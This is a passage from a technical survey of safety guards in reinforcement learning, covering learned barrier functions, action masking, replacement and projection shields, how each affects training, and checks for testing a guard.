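### Barrier functions fitted to data

Engineers usually write barrier functions by hand. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, fit one to data for a small simulated race car. They first learn a model of the car's motion from random steering and throttle commands. They then label states by simulating 22 emergency manoeuvres in the learned model, each for 1.5 seconds. A state counts as safe if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision.

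Many learned barriers use a simpler label, which is whether the state is currently outside all obstacles. In a sample of 12,000 states around an obstacle, the manoeuvres showed that a collision was already unavoidable in 2.6% of the states outside it. This share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37% at speeds above 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the unsafe region extended about 1.5 metres beyond the obstacle on the side the car approached from.

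Testing too few manoeuvres makes the guard more conservative, because it may miss the one that would have saved the car. With a single manoeuvre, the share of lost states appeared to be 6.53%, and this share stopped changing at about 18 manoeuvres. Errors in the learned model are more dangerous, because if the simulated car brakes better than the real one, lost states are labelled safe.

The neural network then has to reproduce these labels for states it has not seen. Vamsi and colleagues measured the share of unsafe states that it rated as safe at different thresholds:

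| Threshold | Obstacles | Walls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

They chose 0.2, the lowest of these values with no false permissions in the test. This is sensible when one kind of error is worse than the other, but the count of zero is slightly optimistic because they used the same states to choose the threshold and measure the result. The labels also come from the learned model, so the test cannot reveal that model's errors.

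The main experiment used 200 track layouts that had played no part in the design. A planner drove the car at 4 metres per second, and a run was unsafe if the car hit something or left the track:

| System | Finished | Unsafe | Stalled | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with a hand-written barrier | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Planner with the learned barrier | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

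The learned guard, a fitted function, removed all 12 unsafe runs, but the number of stalled runs rose by 11. The hand-written barrier, whose proof assumed a simple vehicle model, made driving much more dangerous because that model left out sliding tyres and delays. Still, 200 runs without an accident show only that the learned guard's accident rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

The shield never exceeds the limits of the motor and steering, but it may relax the barrier condition at a penalty. It can therefore always find an action, as it did at all 74,590 recorded steps, but it cannot guarantee that the action is safe. The method also assumes the tyres keep some grip in reserve. At 6 metres per second the front tyres reached their limit, so turning the wheel further no longer had the predicted effect, and the shield steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues have not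 yet tested the method on a real car.

### Known rules and raw images

Sometimes the rules are clear and the difficulty lies in recognising the situation. In Sudoku, a player may write a 1 in a cell only if there is no other 1 in its row or column. But an agent that sees only a picture of handwritten digits cannot apply this rule until it can read them. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn to read from its own rule violations:

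1. A neural network looks at the picture and assigns a probability to every possible description of the board. A logic circuit gives probability zero to impossible descriptions, such as two digits in one cell.
2. The program takes the most likely description and permits the moves that are legal according to it.
3. The agent makes a move and learns only whether it broke a rule.
4. The program adjusts the network to make the result more likely. If writing a 1 was illegal, for example, there is probably another 1 in that row or column.

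Because the rules connect different moves, the agent learns about several of them from one mistake. After training on a single illegal move, the agent became less likely to make four related moves, whereas a learner with a cost limit avoided only the move it had tried.

The following figures are the shares of training episodes with at least one illegal move:

| Task | Cost limit | Learned mask that only discourages moves | Method of Han and colleagues |
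|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 Sudoku | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph (fourth layout) | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| 5-by-5 Sudoku from pictures | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Most of the violations occurred early, before the network had learned to read the board. The logic is exact, so the mask is correct whenever the network's description of the board is correct. But a misread digit often gives another possible board, and then the mask is wrong with no sign of an error. Using only the most likely description also ignores how uncertain that description is. The network can instead calculate the probability that a move is legal, and a cautious designer could require that probability to be at least 99.9%.

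The mask checks only whether the next move is legal. In Sudoku, a legal move can still leave another cell with no legal digit. For a robot, the rule for each action would have to include the necessary lookahead, as the braking-distance formulas do.

### Remembering catastrophes

An agent's only information about the safety objective may be that a catastrophe has just occurred. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) record the state and action that caused each catastrophe in a table, and the guard forbids that action in that state. The table starts empty, so the guard initially permits every action. If the entries are accurate, the guard never forbids a safe action, and its only errors are permitting unsafe ones. Each such error can cause one accident before the state and action are added to the table.

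Finding the right entry is the hard part. Suppose the car with 5 free cells at speed 4 brakes all the way and still hits the wall. Its last action was to brake at speed 2 with no free cells left. Adding that action to the table is useless, since the other actions in that state are just as bad. After three such crashes, the guard would forbid everything there, and only then could a program conclude that entering the state had been the mistake. Repeating this for earlier states would rebuild the backward algorithm, but almost every step would require a crash. Shperberg and colleagues instead assume that the agent is told which action was to blame, for example by experts who investigate the accident or by a simulator that traces the crash back to its cause.

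The guard was tested in a grid world where the agent loses 1,000 points for stepping on lava and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The arrangement of the lava changes between episodes, and some arrangements are common while others are extremely rare. The agent cannot see the lava but receives a code for the current arrangement. It never repeated a mistake and quickly found the best route. Most of the other learners, including the more risk-averse ones, ended up barely moving. When ten agents shared one table, they found the best policy about ten times as fast as with separate tables.

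A table helps only if exactly the same state recurs, which almost never happens in continuous motion. A neural network trained on the table's entries can generalise to similar states, but it may forbid safe actions or even permit a recorded mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the table blocks known mistakes and the network blocks actions that resemble them. If the table becomes too large, a *Bloom filter* can store it in less memory. The filter never misses a recorded entry, but it sometimes matches one that was never recorded, so its only errors are to block actions that the table would allow.

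### Exploring to find the mask

If an invalid action wastes time but endangers no one, the agent can deliberately test which actions are valid. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) is aimed at problems like engineering design, where checking whether a change meets the constraints may take a long simulation. In the paper's model, an action is valid if its score is positive. The score is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Trying an action reveals its exact score, and an invalid action ends the episode.

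Suppose the score is u₁x + u₂y, where x and y describe the action, and u₁² + u₂² is at most 1. The agent tries an action with x = 1 and y = 0 and observes a score of 0.3. So u₁ is 0.3, and u₂ must lie between −0.95 and 0.95. This sorts the remaining actions into three groups:

| Action | Possible scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4, y = 1 | 0.25 to 2.15 | Certainly valid |
| x = −4, y = 1 | −2.15 to −0.25 | Certainly invalid |
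| x = 1, y = 1 | −0.65 to 1.25 | Unknown |

Every mistake rules out at least one unknown direction, so an agent that avoids actions it knows are invalid makes at most d mistakes. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better.

How much reward a mistake loses still depends on when it happens. Reboul and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses among many doors, one of which leads straight to a steady reward. Some other doors lead to a corridor that gives almost as much reward and ends at the same choice of doors. An optimistic agent tries an unknown door at the start of each episode, because it might be the best one, and loses the whole episode's reward if the door is invalid. A better plan is to walk down the corridor, collect the reward and test the unknown door in the last step. The total loss then grows roughly with the sum of the episode length and the number of doors,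 instead of their product.

The planning algorithm finds such opportunities by adding a bonus for reaching an unknown action. It sets the bonus just high enough that the best plan is worth as much as the best plan would be under the most favourable mask that still fits the data. In simulations, this method lost less reward than optimistic planning, especially when the agent already knew a similar mask from an earlier task.

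For a dangerous system, a guard could permit only actions that are certainly valid. This would rule out false permissions, and the agent could still learn, because valid actions reveal scores too. In the example, trying x = 4, y = 1 is safe and reveals u₂, which determines whether each other action is valid. But the argument depends on a correct formula and exact scores. After a crash, an engineer knows that an action was unsafe, but rarely by how much.

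### Checking the learned function

The teacher's four conditions apply to any learned set, whether it comes from a decision tree or a neural network. If a solver can verify them for the model, the guard is safe in that model even if its training was unreliable. Large neural networks are often too complicated to verify this way, so some designers restrict the network's form. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a filter that copies the steps of an optimisation solver and learns its parameters by trial and error. The paper certifies the filter as safe only for systems with linear dynamics.

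Without a proof, an engineer can search for counterexamples by simulation. A program picks states that the guard classifies as safe, takes permitted actions and checks whether the next state still has a permitted action. Each failure becomes a new training example. Once the search finds no more failures, a fresh sample can be used to estimate the remaining error rate. If the guard rejects all of 3,000 independently chosen unsafe actions, then with 95% confidence it permits fewer than 1 in 1,000 such actions. As with the earlier random tests, this figure may not hold for a trained agent, which chooses its actions differently.

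A system can also check the learned component while it runs. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) treat a learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and put a supervisor in charge of it. In a car, the learned policy could replace the fallback controller in the run-time check described earlier and propose an escape by braking or swerving. A wrong escape plan fails the check, so the error causes a false refusal instead of a crash. The check still requires a model, but only of the few seconds until the car has stopped.

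## Training a policy under a guard

An engineer training a policy under a guard has to decide what happens when the agent selects a forbidden action, and what the agent learns from the outcome. Both decisions affect how fast the agent learns, and sometimes whether it learns the task at all, but neither affects safety as long as the agent executes only permitted actions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

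With replacement, the policy chooses freely and the shield checks the choice afterwards. The shield executes a if g(s, a) = 1, and otherwise executes ψ(s), some permitted action. This can come from a fallback controller, or the shield can pick it at random from the permitted set. Projection instead executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

â = the b that minimises dist(a, b) among all b with g(s, b) = 1.

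Masking acts before the choice. For a finite list of actions, a policy network usually computes a score z_a for each action. A *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_a) by the sum over all actions. A masked softmax leaves the forbidden actions out:

π_m(a | s) = g(s, a) e^(z_a) / Σ_b g(s, b) e^(z_b).

When the car is 8 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the guard permits braking and keeping speed but not accelerating. If the unmasked policy brakes with probability 0.2, keeps its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5, the masked policy brakes with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4 and keeps its speed with probability 0.6.

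If the action is a real number, there is no list to strike actions from. Krasowski and colleagues therefore proposed squeezing the whole range of actions into the permitted range. If actions run from l to u and the guard permits l′ to u′, the agent executes

l′ + (a − l)(u′ − l′)/(u − l).

For example, suppose a car can steer by −10 to 10 degrees and the guard currently permits −4 to 4:

| Method | Executed if the policy proposes 3° | Executed if it proposes 7° |
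|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fallback (straight ahead) | 3° | 0° |
| Replacement at random | 3° | anything from −4° to 4° |
| Projection | 3° | 4° |
| Masking by rescaling | 1.2° | 2.8° |

Rescaling also changes proposals that the guard would have permitted. With several action variables, this version requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full action space. If the true permitted set has another shape, the mask must leave part of it out.

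The methods also need different computations. Masking requires the whole set of permitted actions at every step, while replacement requires only a check of the proposed action and one safe alternative. Projection requires a distance between actions, which has no obvious definition for actions such as "open the door" and "wait".

### Why a mask keeps the policy gradient correct

Many learners use a *policy gradient*, an estimate of how to change the network's parameters to raise the expected return. It is proportional to the average of

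Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s),

where Q(s, a) is now the expected return after action a, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy produces. This holds for any policy whose probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. A masked softmax is such a policy, because the mask itself does not depend on the parameters. The learner only has to put π_m in place of π. The derivative of log π_m(a | s) with respect to the score of a permitted action b is then 1 − π_m(b | s) if b = a and −π_m(b | s) if not. For a forbidden action it is zero, so the update neither raises nor lowers that score directly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, credit Huang and Ontañón with the proof, in 2020, that masking leaves the gradient unbiased.

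Training goes wrong if the learner samples from the masked policy but differentiates the unmasked one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, by Yang, Marra and colleagues, describes this mismatch as common in work on shields and as a known cause of poor policies. Suppose that braking and keeping speed both lead to a return of 1. The correct gradient is zero, since neither is better. The mismatched update changes each score in proportion to π_m − π, which is +0.2 for braking, +0.3 for keeping speed and −0.5 for accelerating, so keeping speed gains on braking only because it was more likely to begin with.

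Learners that estimate Q directly need a similar correction. *Q-learning* moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state, and under a guard that maximum must cover permitted actions only. Say γ is 0.9 and the reward is 0. In the next state, the permitted actions have values of 3 and 4, and a forbidden action still has its initial value of 10. The correct target is 3.6. A learner that includes the forbidden action uses 9, and the error persists because the guard never lets the learner try that action and update its value.

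### Actions that pile up on the boundary

Projection sends every forbidden proposal to the edge of the permitted set. If the steering policy proposes angles from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 2, about 93% of its proposals exceed 4 degrees, and the car executes all of them as exactly 4. Replacement by a fallback would similarly make the car drive straight ahead about 93% of the time. Random replacement spreads these actions evenly over the permitted set, which helps exploration but makes it hard for the agent to repeat what worked. In all three cases, the distribution of executed actions differs from the policy's.

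The agent also loses its learning signal at the boundary. Proposals of 5, 7 and 9 degrees all lead to the same steering angle, next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from them which is better, or that 1 degree would have been better than any of them. It can learn only from the few proposals below 4 degrees. With several action variables, the loss is partial, because changing the proposal along a flat boundary still changes the executed action, while moving it further outside does not.

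According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning needs no change under projection if it credits the proposed action, while a policy gradient has to take the projection into account. Doing so makes the gradient correct but doesn't restore the learning signal, because proposing 9 degrees instead of 7 has no effect when both are projected to 4. A penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the signal. At a rate of 0.1 per degree, the penalty is 0.5 for proposing 9 degrees and 0.1 for proposing 5, so the learner can reduce it by moving its proposals back towards the permitted set.

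Projection has another drawback, which Krasowski and colleagues observed in their experiments. An action on the boundary often leaves a small permitted set for the next step, and several such actions in a row can shrink it quickly. With the braking-distance guard, for example, a car that accelerates at the last permitted moment can only brake fully once the control period ends.

### Why learning still converges

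The usual convergence proofs assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a fixed guard preserves this property. Their argument treats the shield and the environment as a single system. Let f(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a. The agent then faces a Markov decision process with

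P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a)) and r′(s, a) = r(s, f(s, a)).

If the shield picks replacements at random from a fixed distribution, P′ and r′ are averages over its picks. A mask gives the original process with fewer actions. In each case, an algorithm that converges on every finite Markov decision process also converges on the guarded one. It finds the best policy available under the guard, so a conservative guard can lower the final reward but cannot prevent convergence. For large neural networks, there is usually no convergence proof, with or without a guard.

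*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves directly that each update in Q-learning with a mask shrinks the gap between any two estimates, as with the discounted safety critic. This still holds with the mask because the maxima of two estimates over the same permitted actions differ by at most the largest gap between the estimates.

**A guard that changes during training** invalidates the argument, because P′ and r′ change with it. Suppose the guard at first replaces "accelerate" with full braking. A learner that credits the proposed action records the results of braking under "accelerate". If new data later tighten the guard's model and it permits acceleration, these records become false. Records credited to the executed action remain correct because the environment has not changed. If the guard changes only a few times, the argument applies again after the last change, but the learner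 then has to unlearn what it inferred from the earlier guards.

A shield can also change without anyone updating the guard. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions the option of replacing a forbidden action with the permitted one that the agent currently values most. The replacement then depends on the agent's value estimates, which change throughout training. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by having the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first permitted one. The list counts as the agent's action, so the shield's rule stays fixed.

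**A guard may have memory that the learner cannot see.** Under the bomb rule, a learner that cannot see the count has to give "stay" a single value, averaged over all counts. That average depends on how often the robot arrives with each count, so it shifts whenever the policy changes. The same happens with a hidden violation budget. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner does not need the shield's internal state if the specification is a plain invariant and the current observation is enough to determine the permitted actions.

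### What to learn from a replaced action

When the shield changes an action, the learner can store the result in four ways. Suppose the policy proposes 7 degrees, the car steers 4 degrees and the reward is 1. The penalty, if there is one, is 0.5:

| Method | What the learner records |
|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 7° earned 1 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty | 7° earned 0.5 |
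| Credit the executed action | 4° earned 1 |
| Both | 7° earned 0.5, and 4° earned 1 |

If the update credits the action the learner proposed, the learner is training on the shield and environment as a single process, so the convergence argument applies directly. However, this training does not discourage the learner from proposing forbidden actions, so the final policy may rely on the shield to correct them.

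If the learner credits the outcome to the executed action rather than the proposed one, its data describe the environment accurately. This suits *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. *On-policy* algorithms assume that the current policy chose the action, but the guard's replacement may be one that the policy would almost never choose. The learner also never receives a value for the forbidden proposal, so a network that overestimates that value may keep proposing the same action.

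A penalty discourages the policy from proposing actions the guard forbids. In principle, it leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because a policy that proposes only permitted actions never incurs it. But an agent that is still exploring incurs it often in places where the guard forbids many actions, and may learn to avoid those places even if the best route runs through them.

### The first experiments

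Alshiekh and colleagues tried several of these choices in 2017. In one grid world, a robot had to visit two regions in turn while another robot circled the centre. The learner submitted either one action or a ranked list of three, with or without a penalty for forbidden proposals. Only the list of three without a penalty led to the shortest path. A list gives the learner more information per step because the learner can update every rejected action as well as the executed one, up to four in total.

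Penalties did less harm in the grid world with bombs, where a shielded learner with a list of three actions and penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded learner with a large crash penalty did not. The benefit of the shield varied in the other experiments. The simulated car learned faster with the shield and never crashed, but without it the car still crashed at the end of training. For the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones took much less time. In the submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the learning curve.

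Krasowski and colleagues later compared all three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor in place despite disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, continuous PPO, and discrete PPO. They trained each configuration ten times, and all three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states.

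No guarded learner ever violated the safety condition, whereas the unguarded ones still did after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more on average than projection or masking, and the shield intervened less often than under projection. The way of assigning credit also mattered:

- A constant penalty for forbidden proposals gave the best results for both replacement and projection. The average reward was even higher than that of the unguarded learners.
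- Without a penalty, crediting the proposed action worked much worse under projection than under replacement, as the missing signal at the boundary would lead one to expect.
- Crediting the executed action helped under projection and hurt under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement is usually further from the proposal, and so less likely under the current policy. The effect was strongest for PPO, which is on-policy.

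They recommend replacement for continuous actions and masking for discrete ones. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or similar formulation already exists, partly because small numerical errors often left the optimisation without a solution. The comparison is fair in that all the methods used the same safe set, but it covers only two small tasks. The rescaling mask, which could use only a centred box within the permitted set, did well on the pendulum and gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

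### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that a mask doesn't harm the gradient, but it doesn't explain why learners without a mask often do much worse. Zabounidis and colleagues found a mechanism for this gap. They call an action valid if its preconditions hold and it doesn't lead to catastrophe.

Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which is useless anywhere else. Each time it tries "descend" in the corridor, it wastes a step, so the update lowers that action's score. But the network uses largely the same internal features for the corridor and the staircase, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time it gets there, it has almost stopped trying "descend".

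The theorem makes this precise for a network whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features φ(s). Let a be an action that is valid in an unvisited state s* but invalid in every state visited so far, and let all n actions start out equally likely. After T updates,

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T)/n.

Here K_T adds up the pushes from all the updates. Each push is the learning rate times

φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)],

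where A(s, a) measures how much worse a is than the policy's average choice in a visited state s. The theorem needs two conditions. Invalid actions must be worse than the best valid one in every visited state, and the product above must be positive, which means that s* resembles the visited states in the network's features.

With 43 actions, each starts at a probability of 0.023. A total push of 3 lowers the bound to about 0.001, and a push of 5.4 lowers it to 0.0001. The bound falls exponentially with K_T but can fall more slowly with the number of updates, because each push is proportional to how often the agent still tries the action. An *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, stops the probability from falling to zero, but it also makes the agent keep trying invalid actions. A mask avoids this trade-off because an invalid action has no probability and receives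 no push.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and in a corridor of the dungeon game MiniHack, with 11 actions. In Craftax, the unmasked agent chose a valid action in fewer than 15% of steps early in training. Its probability of descending when it stood on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, that probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

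The final scores differed less:

| Network | Craftax without mask | Craftax with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| With memory | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Largest | 43.9 | 45.6 |

In the simpler version of Craftax, the largest network did slightly worse with a mask (18.9) than without one (19.2). So an unmasked learner can recover, but it takes longer. In the MiniHack corridor, the network with memory reached the full return after 29% of its training frames without a mask and 16% with one.

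Masking gives the network little training signal about which actions are valid, and the masked agents' scores collapsed without the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added a second training task, predicting the mask from the network's own features. With the true mask still in place, this raised the largest network's Craftax score from 45.6 to 48.8 but did not improve the two smaller networks' scores.

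### Masks for a probabilistic guard

In most of these games, an invalid action only wastes time. Pranger and Könighofer studied masks where a wrong action can end the run. They used a tool that computes a probabilistic guard from a model and passes it to standard learning software as a mask. If no action meets the risk limit, the mask allows the least risky ones.

In the first grid world, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava, and the tiles push it sideways with probability 0.1. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the masked learners earned a high reward early and had few accidents. The unmasked learner eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

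In the second, an opponent patrols the grid, and the guard allows no risk of being caught, whatever the opponent does. The unmasked learner never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low, while the masked learner soon reached the goal reliably. As with the delivery drone in Könighofer and colleagues' demonstration, the guard had already solved the hard part of the task. Each result is an average over five runs, and the study did not train agents with replacement for comparison.

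### Value estimates that match the guard

Masks and projections can also fail if they constrain the agent's moves but not the learner's value estimates. Cai and colleagues tested this on Atari games. Their learner can propose any action, and a shield projects the proposal onto the permitted set. When the learner updates its values, it averages only over actions permitted in the next state. It trains on a mixture of recorded games and its own play.

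The following scores compare this method with a mask that acts only at execution:

| Game | No guard | Mask at execution only | Guard in execution and value updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,894 | 2,150 | 3,062 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,124 | 3,427 | 4,686 |
| Q*bert | 10,217 | 12,386 | 14,627 |
| Bank Heist | 473 | 613 | 1,346 |
| Hero | 6,146 | 6,182 | 6,872 |

A second experiment tested the full system with parts removed one at a time. Without the guarded value updates, the score in Breakout fell from 562 to 416, below the 434 of a version with no guard. In Q*bert, it fell from 17,464 to 13,478, below the 13,867 with no guard. In four other games, a guard without these updates still did better than no guard.

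These results fit the Q-learning example above, in which an untested action inflates the target. But the tables don't include the spread between runs, and the paper reports two different Seaquest scores for the full method, 3,062 and 7,245, so only comparisons within one experiment are very informative. Atari actions are combinations of joystick moves and a button, with no natural distance between them, so projection in these games is closer to replacement than to the steering example.

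### Continuous masks for robot arms

The box-shaped mask is too crude for a robot arm reaching between objects, so *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask that can follow a more complicated region. At each step, the program samples possible joint positions near the current one, checks them for collisions in a simulator and fits a region with flat sides around the collision-free positions. It then shortens the proposed movement without changing its direction. D is the distance the arm could move in that direction under its normal limits, and R is the distance to the edge of the region. If R is smaller than D, the program multiplies the movement by R/D.

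In the steering example, this *ray mask* gives the same results as rescaling. It shortens even safe movements towards an obstacle, so the arm slows as it approaches. Beaudin and colleagues prefer this to projection, which would put every unsafe proposal on the edge of the region and make the arm work just short of a collision.

They tested the mask on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can among other objects, in 200 attempts. The comparison method, RAIL, predicts the arm's motion with a simplified model and corrects actions by optimisation:

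| Shield | Task completed | Time steps in collision | Time steps in which the shield intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| Ray mask | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

The ray mask intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but disturbed the task less. Frequent small corrections can therefore be less disruptive than rare large ones. Part of the advantage comes from the program's fallback, which moves the arm towards the centre of the free space when the program cannot confirm a safe region in time. With a fallback that only stopped the arm, the success rate fell from 66% to 44%.

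Beaudin and colleagues tested a policy on a real robot arm with an obstacle in its path, which the policy had never encountered before. Without the shield, the arm completed 52% of 25 runs but hit something in all of them. With the shield, it completed 44% without a collision. The remaining failures came mostly from a loop in which the policy pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it back. The mask was added only after training, so the policy could not learn a way round the obstacle. The experiment therefore supports ray masks as a way of enforcing a guard but does not yet show how well an agent learns under one. Beaudin and colleagues propose training with the mask as the next step.

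### Turning the guard into a reward

Solving a projection for many vehicles at once can take too long. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, therefore use a barrier function only to shape the reward. The barrier inequality holds if a certain quantity ψ is at least zero. Instead of forbidding actions with a negative ψ, they penalise them by

min(−ψ/c, 1),

where c is a threshold. With c = 0.2, a ψ of −0.05 costs 0.25, and anything below −0.2 costs 1. The learner gets a graded warning before it crashes, and the warning depends on what all the vehicles are about to do.

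In a simulated intersection, vehicles earned 1 for each exit and lost 1 for each collision over 60 seconds, with a deduction for rough driving. The comparison used two common penalties, one for short distances and one for a short time to collision:

| Penalty based on | Average total over all settings | Standard deviation across settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
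| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier method's main advantage is that its penalty is easy to tune. At its best setting, the time-to-collision penalty performed almost as well. The averages also depend on which settings the experiment included, and the barrier method had only one safety parameter to set, while the others had two.

Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a projection would have corrected the trained policies. By their measure, the correction was 1.3% for the best barrier policy, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. A shield would rarely need to correct a policy like this, but without a shield the policy has no guarantee. The penalty for endangering other vehicles is averaged over all of them and makes up a third of the safety term. With ten other vehicles, the worst possible violation towards one of them lowers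 the reward by about 0.03 per step, while driving at full speed adds as much as 0.1.

### Probabilistic logic shields

All the masks so far treat an action as either permitted or forbidden. If a camera reports an obstacle with a probability of 80%, a guard has to turn this into a yes or no by means of a threshold. Yang and colleagues instead multiply each action's probability by its chance of being safe and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

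π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) P(safe | s, b).

If every chance is 0 or 1, this is exactly the masked softmax. An engineer writes the safety knowledge as logical rules with probabilities, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". In their example, a neural network puts the chance of an obstacle at 0.8 in front of the car, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Accelerating is then safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose also that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are safe:

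| Action | Original probability | Chance of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Reweighting raises the chance that the car's next action is safe from 52% to 68%, and Yang and colleagues prove that it never lowers this chance. But it is a soft guard, and here the car still accelerates more than a quarter of the time.

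Training can also counteract the reweighting. If accelerating earns a lot of reward, the network may raise its original probability to 0.99 and leave 0.01 for braking. The reweighted policy then accelerates about 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore add a *safety loss*, which is a chosen weight times −log of the probability that the reweighted policy's next action is safe. The loss is zero for a completely safe policy. They found that neither the reweighting nor the loss was enough on its own.

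Since the calculation is differentiable, the learner can use the correct gradient, that of π⁺. From the rules, it also learns about actions it never takes. If the safety information is perfect, the method converges to an optimal policy, for the same reason as ordinary masking. The rules compile once into a circuit that is quick to evaluate, although the circuit's size can grow exponentially with the number of rules. So far, the method handles only discrete actions. In the example, the probabilities cover only the next step, so an action that makes a crash unavoidable two steps later would count as safe unless the rules account for it.

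### Why the recommendations differ

Krasowski and colleagues favour replacement for continuous actions, Beaudin and colleagues favour masking, and Cai and colleagues got their best scores with projection. Much of this disagreement comes from implementation details. The mask that performed worse than replacement on the quadrotor was limited to a centred box, whereas the ray mask follows the shape of the free space. Cai and colleagues gained a good deal from restricting value updates to permitted actions, which a learner with a mask can also do.

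Penalties for proposing forbidden actions helped on the quadrotor but hurt in the grid world with the circling robot. The suppression theorem may explain the difference, since such a penalty makes forbidden actions worse in every visited state, which is the theorem's first condition. A hovering quadrotor needs similar actions all the time, so learning to avoid extreme ones does little harm. But when success depends on an action the guard seldom permits, such as entering a narrow gap in traffic, a penalty can teach the agent to avoid that action before the guard first permits it.

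For a short list of actions, a mask is therefore the natural first choice, provided that the learner uses it in both its gradient and its value updates. It avoids the suppression problem and needs no penalty. Pranger and Könighofer note that masking requires a learning algorithm that supports it, while replacement works with any algorithm but may introduce bias. For continuous actions, the choice depends more on what the engineer already has. If the engineer has only a check and a fallback controller, replacement is the practical option, and a small penalty is worth trying. If a barrier function is available, projection is easy to add, but the learner then needs a penalty that grows with the distance to the permitted set, or some other signal that indicates the direction back to it.

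## Testing a guard and recognising how it fails

A guard can be wrong without causing a single collision in tests, because the agent may never reach the states in which the guard permits something dangerous. An engineer therefore has to test the guard itself as well as the agent's record under it. Five checks do this, in the following order:

| Question | Test | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
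| Is the guard sound for its model? | Follow every permitted action to every outcome in the model | The computation of the guard contains an error |
| Does the model cover reality? | Compare each recorded step with the outcomes in the model | The safety proof does not apply |
| How many safe actions does the guard forbid? | Compare it with the most permissive guard, or with recorded safe behaviour | The agent loses reward, or users switch the guard off |
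| How often does it intervene? | Count the proposals that the shield changes | The policy may depend on the shield |
| Does every reachable state keep a permitted action? | Search the model from the starting states, and log every test | A fallback controller has to take over |

Checking soundness requires no agent. A program tries every permitted action in every state and confirms that each outcome in the model is free of violations and has a permitted action of its own. This program is much simpler than the one that computed the guard, so it is less likely to contain the same mistake. Planting an error in the guard tests whether the program can find one. For the water tank described earlier, permitting the valve to open at 94 litres instead of 93 should make the check fail.

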